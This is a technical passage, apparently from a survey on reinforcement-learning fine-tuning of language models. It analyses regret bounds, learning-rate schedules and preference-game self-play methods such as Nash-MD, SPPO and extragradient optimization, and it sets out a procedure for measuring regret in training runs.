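The best learning rate, $\eta=\sqrt{8D/T}$, depends on the length of the run. Misjudging that length loosens the regret bound only slightly at first. For $T=1{,}000$ rounds and $D=20$ nats, the best rate is 0.4. If the developer keeps that rate and continues to 4,000 rounds, the bound is 250, compared with 200 for a rate tuned to 4,000. At 100,000 rounds it is 5,050, compared with 1,000 for a rate tuned to that length. With a constant rate, the bound on average regret never falls below $\eta/8$, which is 0.05 here.

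A learner that doesn't know when it will stop can lower the rate as it goes. Suppose it uses dual averaging, which recomputes the policy from the sum of all past rewards, with rate $\eta_t$ in round $t$. As long as the rate never rises,

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T\;\le\;\frac{D}{\eta_T}+\frac18\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

Setting $\eta_t=2\sqrt{D/t}$ gives regret of at most $\sqrt{TD}$ at every $T$. This is $\sqrt2$ times the bound when the number of rounds is known in advance, so the learner needs twice as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret.

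When the learning rate is lowered, dual averaging applies the lower rate to all past rewards. In ordinary gradient training, the early rewards have already changed the weights at the higher rate, so they keep more influence than later ones. The same happens in mirror descent with a decaying rate, and its regret can then be linear.

For example, suppose two actions, A and B, start with equal probability. A earns 1 in each of the first 250 rounds, and B earns 1 in each of the next 750. Each earns 0 otherwise. With $\eta_t$ proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, mirror descent gives the first quarter of the run about as much total weight as the other three quarters, so it keeps choosing A almost to the end and its regret is about 455. Dual averaging with the same schedule has regret of at most 26. In longer runs with the same proportions, mirror descent's regret approaches half the number of rounds.

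Common schedules decay less steeply than this. The self-play recipe lowers its learning rate along a cosine curve planned for 300 steps, from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-8}$. Because it stops at step 200, the last updates still use about a third of the initial rate. If the weights accumulated rewards as mirror descent does, lessons from the first opponents would count three times as much as lessons from the last. When opponents change and the length of the run is known, the regret bound favours a constant rate. (For a fixed reward, a lower rate late in the run can still help by reducing sampling noise.)

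These learning rates aren't directly comparable with $\eta$, because optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient. KL per update is easier to compare. One exact update moves the policy by at most $\eta^2/8$ nats, which equals $D/T$ at the best rate, or 0.02 for a comparator 20 nats away and 1,000 rounds. *LoGRA* (2026) sets a KL budget for each update and lowers it from 0.0002 to 0.00002 per token over 300 updates. For 1,000-token responses, these budgets add up to 33 nats. A constant rate with the same total would be the best rate for a comparator 33 nats away, and the bound against that comparator after 300 rounds is 0.23 per round. In a longer run, the budget fell over 1,000 updates and then stayed constant. That schedule suits a limited run but not an indefinite one.

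### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. They usually test this by giving the base model and the trained model the same number of attempts per problem.

On mathematics, the trained model's lead often disappears as the number of attempts grows. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, drew up to 512 responses to each of 120 AIME problems from Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained with GRPO:

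| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model learned to solve 29 school-level problems that it had previously got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 sampled attempts, and its average success rate on them was 23.5%, so correct answers were not rare before training. The paper also finds that sustained training can modestly improve reasoning itself.

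The base model's best-of-256 policy solves 62% of the AIME problems and is at most 5.5 nats from the base model. Exact multiplicative weights would come within 0.08 of such a comparator on average over 460 rounds, the length of Zhang and colleagues' run. The trained model solves only 20% in a single attempt. The comparison is loose, because the guarantee covers only training prompts and the AIME problems were not among them. Still, the gap suggests that the run fell far short of what the base model's own samples made possible. Even if training only sharpens the base model, doing so fully would be a large improvement.

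High pass@$n$ scores can also overstate a base model's ability, because some correct answers may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Lucky guesses don't affect the regret calculation, since a checker rewards them like any other right answer, but they weaken the claim that the base model could already solve the problem.

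Zhang and colleagues generated responses with the base model but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This hybrid solved 67.5% of problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model did, and nearly matched the trained model in a single attempt. The hybrid's lead over the base model was not statistically significant. Training had therefore taught the model useful choices, but its loss of diversity partly hid their benefit.

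The strongest contrary evidence comes from tasks with several steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that, for agents that use tools, the trained model's lead over the base model grows with the number of attempts. Training produced this lead mainly by favouring strategies the base model already had, especially in how it used the information it retrieved. A strategy with several steps can be very rare even if each step is fairly common, so making each step more likely can make the whole strategy likely enough to appear in a feasible number of attempts.

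A right-or-wrong reward gives no such help on a problem where every sampled answer fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that these are the problems at the edge of a model's ability, and that training needs some added structure before the model can learn from the reward on them. This agrees with Foster and colleagues' lower bound on the work needed to reach responses that the base model rarely gives.

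Changing how a model represents a problem can matter more than extending the run. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, trained Qwen3-4B on logic puzzles with the same reinforcement learning algorithm in two formats. In the first, the model saw all its previous moves, and in the second it saw only the current state of the puzzle, which a separately trained model estimated. With the second format, success rose from 2.5% to 76.1% on Sokoban, a box-pushing game, and from 0.2% to 75.0% on Futoshiki, a number puzzle. The low scores were therefore not a limit of reinforcement learning as such, though the experiment doesn't show that a longer run in the first format would have reached the same solutions.

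## Which training methods were designed to have no regret, and how can regret be measured?

Several methods for learning from human preferences start from a no-regret algorithm, usually multiplicative weights, and train the model against itself. Their guarantees assume exact or nearly exact updates, and several apply only to the average of all policies in the run, but developers deploy a single checkpoint. To estimate regret in a real run, a developer can save every opponent or judge, train a new policy against the full sequence, and compare its reward with the original learner's.

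### The preference game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) treats learning from preferences as a game between two policies. Both answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability $\mathcal P(y\succ y')$ that a randomly chosen person prefers its response $y$ to the other response $y'$. The two payoffs add to 1, so one policy can gain only if the other loses the same amount. A policy in Nash equilibrium with itself wins at least half the time against every other policy.

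The usual alternative is a reward model, which gives each response one score. Scores cannot represent cyclic preferences, which a group of people can have even if no individual does. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three equally large groups compare three responses. Two thirds of choices favour the second over the first, the first over the third, and the third over the second. The equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. If one group's share falls by a percentage point, the equilibrium probabilities move only to 0.338, 0.338 and 0.323, but a policy that maximizes a fitted reward gives the same response every time.

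In self-play, the reward in round $t$ is a response's win rate against the current policy, $r_t(y)=\mathcal P(y\succ\pi_t)$. This reward changes whenever the policy does, so guarantees for a fixed reward don't apply. But regret takes a simple form. The learner always earns exactly one half against itself, and a comparator's average reward is its win rate against the average policy $\bar\pi_T$, which picks one of the $T$ rounds at random and answers with that round's policy. Therefore

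$$\frac{\mathrm{Regret}_T}{T}=\max_\pi\,\mathcal P(\pi\succ\bar\pi_T)-\frac12 .$$

Regret per round is the best challenger's win rate against the average policy, minus 50%. With exact multiplicative weights, a challenger whose KL divergence from the starting policy is $D$ nats wins at most $\frac12+\sqrt{D/(2T)}$ of the time after $T$ rounds. For a challenger 20 nats away, the limit after 1,000 rounds is 60%.

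### Self-play with multiplicative weights

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version of this result for its method, SPO. If a no-regret algorithm trains on win rates against its own current policy, its average policy approaches equilibrium as fast as its average regret shrinks. A second copy of the model is unnecessary, because two identical learners in a symmetric game would make the same updates.

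For tasks with several steps, SPO runs multiplicative weights separately at every history. After $T$ rounds, the distance from equilibrium is at most $8H\sqrt{\ln|A|/T}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, $|A|$ is the number of actions per step, and payoffs range from −1 to 1. With responses of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this bound falls below 1 only after about 740 million rounds.

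The practical version of SPO replaces multiplicative weights with a standard algorithm such as PPO, so it loses the no-regret guarantee. It scores each new attempt by its win rate against a queue of 10 to 100 recent attempts, and returns the checkpoint that does best on validation data. Swamy and colleagues tested it on simulated control tasks and a small game with three options, and left language models to future work.

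*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies the same update to language models under the similar name SPPO. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, sets out the steps. In each round, the developer samples several responses per prompt, estimates each one's win rate $\hat r$ against the others, and fits the new policy by minimizing the average of

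$$\Big(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\eta\big(\hat r(y)-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2 .$$

SPPO's theorem covers the average policy and assumes that the model can represent the exact solution of every round. The implementation replaces the exact update's normalizer, $\ln Z_t$, with the constant $\eta/2$. By Hoeffding's lemma, $\ln Z_t$ lies between $\eta/2$ and $\eta/2+\eta^2/8$, so the error is small only when $\eta$ is small. SPPO uses the same regression as Moonshot's Kimi models, with win rates as rewards. Because a policy's average win rate against itself is always one half, SPPO doesn't have to estimate the baseline.

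In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fit the same target by comparing pairs of responses, as REBEL does. They prove that each round's policy comes close to the exact update if the model can represent that update, its log-ratios are bounded, and the samples cover the relevant responses. They expect the remaining errors to add to SPO's bound. Their theoretical algorithm returns the uniform mixture of all its policies, which they call unrealistic to deploy.

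The practical algorithm also returns the best checkpoint on validation data, and it replaces win rates with labels for the better and worse response in each pair. GPT-4-Turbo scored five samples from the model and one answer of its own on a six-point scale, and training used only pairs with a clear difference in score. Preferences derived from one such set of scores cannot form a cycle, so the experiment hardly tested the cyclic preferences that the theory was designed to handle.

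Over three rounds, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 7% to 25%. A run with about ten times as much data reached 34% after six rounds. But six rounds are too few for the regret bound to be very informative. In self-play, regret per round can't exceed one half, and even with exact updates, the bound is below one half only for challengers less than 3 nats from the starting model.

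Rosset and colleagues also point out that each exact update beats its predecessor more than half the time. That does not guarantee overall progress, because when preferences are cyclic, each policy in a sequence can beat the one before it and the sequence can still return to where it began.

### Why the last policy can cycle

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between the average policy and the last one. Let a win earn 1, a tie one half and a loss 0. The equilibrium $u$ plays each move a third of the time and earns one half against anything. With $u$ as the comparator, the formula for the change in KL divergence under multiplicative weights gives

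$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,\pi_t)=\ln Z_t-\frac{\eta}{2}\;\ge\;0.$$

The inequality holds because the exponential is convex and the learner's average reward against itself is one half. The inequality is strict unless the policy is already $u$, so every exact update from any other policy moves it further from equilibrium.

Suppose the learner starts with rock at 50% and the other moves at 25% each, and uses $\eta=0.1$. It shifts towards paper, then scissors, then rock again, taking roughly 220 rounds per cycle. After 1,000 rounds, the regret bound guarantees that no move beats the average policy more than 52.6% of the time. But in every round, however long the run lasts, some move beats the current policy at least 56% of the time, so choosing the best checkpoint doesn't remove this weakness.

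Swamy and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a simulated four-legged robot trained on cyclic preferences about where it should end up. The robot's final position kept moving around a circle as training continued. The average over training matched the expected equilibrium, though no single policy did.

A developer could deploy the average policy by storing every checkpoint and choosing one at random for each response. Averaging the weights instead takes less storage, but a network with averaged weights does not in general give the average of the networks' probabilities. Munos and colleagues tested weight averaging with two settings of a moving average, and the averaged model beat the last checkpoint 66% of the time with one setting and 48% with the other.

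### Methods whose last policy converges

Nash-MD, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, stops the cycling by adding a penalty. Each player's payoff becomes its win rate minus $\tau$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy, plus $\tau$ times the opponent's. This regularized game has exactly one equilibrium, $\pi^\star_\tau$. Each round has two steps:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\,\mathcal P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)} .$$

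The first step pulls the policy slightly towards the reference. The second applies multiplicative weights, with win rates against the mixture $\tilde\pi_t$ as the rewards. If every response has its own logit, the updates are exact and $\eta$ falls like $2/(\tau t)$, then after $T$ rounds

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star_\tau\,\|\,\pi_T)\;\le\;\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)} .$$

This theorem applies to the last policy, so the developer doesn't need old checkpoints. But it applies only to a game in which the opponent is always $\tilde\pi_t$, and it does not guarantee low regret against arbitrary rewards.

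The penalty also changes the equilibrium, so a challenger $D$ nats from the reference policy can beat $\pi^\star_\tau$ with probability up to $\frac12+\tau D$. Keeping that probability to at most 60% for challengers 20 nats away requires $\tau \le 0.005$. At $\tau = 0.005$, the theorem guarantees that the last policy is within 0.1 nats of equilibrium only after 3.2 million rounds.

Munos and colleagues list how their language-model version differs from this algorithm. It takes one gradient step per round instead of solving each round exactly. It mixes the learner and the reference policy token by token, which gives a different distribution from mixing whole responses. It also tunes the mixing weight separately from the penalty.

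Munos and colleagues trained small T5X models to summarize text and used PaLM 2 Large, a much larger model, to compare the summaries. With a mixing weight of 0.125, Nash-MD beat ordinary self-play in 59% of comparisons and a conventional reward-model baseline in 60%. A model trained only against the fixed initial policy lost to that baseline 85% of the time. They caution that the reward-model baseline used a different learned model of preferences, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

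Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, criticize methods that define each new policy as the solution of an inner optimization problem. In practice, training takes only a few steps on that problem, and the errors accumulate. Their method looks ahead instead. It computes a trial policy $\pi_{t+1/2}$, then goes back to the original weights and makes the real update with win rates against the trial policy:

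$$\theta_{t+1/2}=(1-\eta\tau)\,\theta_t+\eta\tau\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+\eta\,\mathcal P(\cdot\succ\pi_t),$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\tau)\,\theta_t+\eta\tau\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+\eta\,\mathcal P(\cdot\succ\pi_{t+1/2}).$$

Here $\theta$ holds one logit per response. With exact win rates and $\eta\le1/(\tau+3)$, the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium to the last policy shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ per round. For $\tau=0.005$, a run that starts at the reference policy gets within 0.1 nats of that equilibrium after about 4,150 rounds, compared with the 3.2 million that Nash-MD's theorem requires.

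The following table shows how a small deviation from the equal mix changes over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors under each method, with $\eta=0.1$. The values come from a linear approximation near equilibrium, and the reference policy is the equal mix.

| Method | Deviation of the last policy, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 1.52 |
| Extragradient, no penalty | 0.66 |
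| Nash-MD, $\tau=0.05$ | 0.010 |
| Extragradient, $\tau=0.05$ | 0.004 |

Looking ahead alone reverses the outward drift, but the penalty causes most of the inward movement at this learning rate. If the reference policy were not the equal mix, the penalized methods would converge to a point between it and that mix.

Zhou and colleagues also allow for noise in the win rates. With $N$ possible responses and noise of variance about $\sigma^2$, this adds at most $4\sigma^2\ln(3N)/\tau$ nats. For 1,000-token responses and $\tau=0.005$, keeping this term below 0.1 nats would take about 23 million comparisons for every possible response, so the theorem is close to a full-feedback result.

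The implementation avoids the inner loop by replacing each update with a gradient step on a regression loss over pairs of responses, an online version of identity preference optimization (IPO). With a neural network, however, shared weights can still prevent the exact update. In the paper's language-model experiments, the method had higher win rates than the baselines after the same number of epochs. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) narrows the gap between theory and practice by proving that the last policy of online IPO converges when the policy is a parameterized model.

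### More than two players

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, consider a model that gives $k$ responses and lets the user pick one. A two-player equilibrium can work poorly here. If 51% of users prefer response A and 49% prefer B, the equilibrium policy always gives A, so more samples add nothing, and a rival that gives B still wins with 49% of users.

They replace the two-player game with one for $k+1$ players, in which a player wins if the user prefers its response to all the others. In a symmetric equilibrium, every player wins with probability $1/(k+1)$, and no player can raise that by changing its policy. Any rival therefore wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time against $k$ samples from the equilibrium policy, so the user prefers one of the samples at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time, which is 90% for nine samples. No other method can guarantee more in general.

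Cai and Zheng describe a concurrent proposal for a multiplayer game in which each player's reward is its average win rate against the others. The two-player equilibrium policy is still an equilibrium of that game, so in theory the extra players bring no advantage. In experiments, however, training against varied opponents improved results.

With more than two players, low regret alone guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, so an algorithm for Cai and Zheng's game needs a further argument to show that it reaches anything stronger. Cai and Zheng prove convergence results for self-play, but only for the idealized game with a finite list of responses. A language-model implementation would again have to approximate the updates.

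The regret guarantee can be much stronger when every player uses the same rule. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) studies a version of multiplicative weights that replaces $r_t$ with $2r_t-r_{t-1}$, which amounts to guessing that the latest change in reward will continue. If all players use it with full feedback and a small enough constant learning rate, each player's total regret stays below a constant however long the game lasts. The proof does not establish how that constant grows with the number of actions, so it gives no usable figure for games whose actions are texts.

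### A regret claim for language-model agents

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, claim sublinear regret for a group of language models. One model answers questions, and three others label each answer as correct or incorrect. The labelling models receive rewards for informative agreement with each other. Under this reward rule, truthful labelling is the best strategy if the questions are similar and the models' errors are independent. All of them update by multiplicative weights.

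The theorem bounds regret by a constant times $\sqrt T$. It assumes that each model's payoff is concave in its policy near the truthful policy and that policies stay in that region. It does not cover fine-tuning the models' weights.

The experiments don't appear to change the models' weights either. Chen and colleagues call their method training-free. They first extract each model's initial probabilities, which takes about ten minutes per 1,000 questions on a large GPU, and then run ten updates on batches of eight questions. On an older consumer GPU, the updates for all datasets took under 20 seconds, far too little time to fine-tune three 7-billion-parameter models. The learner seems to be a small table of label probabilities, so exact multiplicative-weights updates are easy to compute.

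The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 51% to 71% on the knowledge benchmark MMLU and from 71% to 87% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 9% to 23%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Chen and colleagues report accuracy but do not report a measurement of regret.

### Tests in games with known equilibria

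In a small game, researchers can compute how far a policy is from equilibrium, as Swamy and colleagues did for a game with three options and cyclic preferences. SPO came very close to the exact equilibrium for a range of group sizes, while training on a continually updated reward model usually produced a policy that chose one option almost every time.

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph et al., 2025) compared training methods by exploitability, or how much a best-responding opponent can gain. Specialized methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimization did not outperform PPO and similar policy-gradient methods.

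This suggests that PPO-like training finds policies at least as hard to exploit as the specialized methods do. But low exploitability at the end of training doesn't imply low regret, because a run could perform badly for most of its length and still finish near equilibrium. Multiplicative weights in rock-paper-scissors has the opposite result, with low regret but high final exploitability. The comparison also doesn't contradict the linear regret that Hennes and colleagues found for the plain policy gradient, since their example uses a sequence of rewards chosen to cause it.

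### How to measure regret in a fine-tuning run

Regret compares the learner with a fixed policy on the rewards that actually occurred, so the developer has to be able to recreate those rewards. The procedure has four steps:

1. In every round, save the opponent or judge that produced the reward, along with the learner's policy.
2. After the run, train a comparator against the whole saved sequence. At each training step, pick a saved round at random and score the comparator's responses with that round's opponent or judge.
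3. On new prompts, measure the comparator's average reward over the saved rounds.
4. On the same prompts, measure the reward that each saved version of the learner earns in its own round. Subtract the average from the comparator's.

Training the comparator is an ordinary fixed-reward problem, because the saved opponents no longer learn. The developer must save the opponents themselves, since old transcripts don't show how an opponent would have replied to a different argument. Saving a 7-billion-parameter opponent in each of 200 rounds takes about 2.8 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving it only every tenth round would cut this to 280 gigabytes and should lose little if the opponent changes slowly.

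For the comparator $\hat\pi$, the true difference is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J_t(\hat\pi)-J_t(\pi_t)\big]\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{Regret}_T}{T},$$

where $J_t$ is expected reward in round $t$. Regret is defined by the best possible comparator, and training may find a worse one, so the result is only a lower bound. A clearly positive result proves that the learner had regret. A result near zero might mean that regret is low, or that the comparator failed to find the same rare responses as the learner did.

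A developer can tighten the bound by trying several comparators. The learner's saved checkpoints and best-of-$n$ sampling from the base model can both be used without further training. The developer should choose the best one on one set of prompts and measure it on another, because the highest of many noisy scores is biased upwards. For rewards between 0 and 1, 10,000 independent pairs of scores give a standard error of at most 0.007, which is small enough to detect regret of 0.02 per round.

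To track how regret grows, the developer could repeat the calculation for the first 100, 200, 400 and 800 rounds, with a separate comparator for each, and see whether regret per round falls. But the result would apply only to the opponents that appeared in that run.

The procedure is simpler in self-play on preferences because the learner's average win rate is one half by definition. The developer only needs to train a challenger against randomly chosen old checkpoints and measure its win rate.

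### Why attacking the final model measures something else

Buhl and colleagues suggest a related test for debate. After training, a developer freezes one debater, Alice, and continues to train her opponent, Bob. If Alice's reward barely falls, this is some evidence that she was not avoiding good strategies during training. This test measures how exploitable Alice's final policy is. To measure her regret, the developer would instead keep all the old versions of Bob fixed and look for a policy for Alice that does better against them.

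The two measurements can give opposite results. A player who always chooses rock against an opponent who always chooses scissors has no regret, but an attacker who plays paper beats that player every time. After 1,000 rounds of multiplicative weights in the earlier example, regret is at most 0.026 per round, but an attacker beats the final policy at least 56% of the time.

An attack can measure regret if it targets all the saved versions of a player. Training a new Bob against Alice's saved versions gives a lower bound on Bob's regret, and training a new Alice against Bob's saved versions gives a lower bound on hers. In a zero-sum debate, the two players' true regrets per round add up to exactly the total they could gain by deviating from their average policies. A developer who wants evidence that average play is near equilibrium therefore needs both measurements.

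None of the preference-game papers above reports this measurement for a language model. They compare trained models by win rate or benchmark score, and the oracle-based debate experiment didn't measure regret either. The experiments that Park and Ozdaglar cite measured regret, but only for models with frozen weights.
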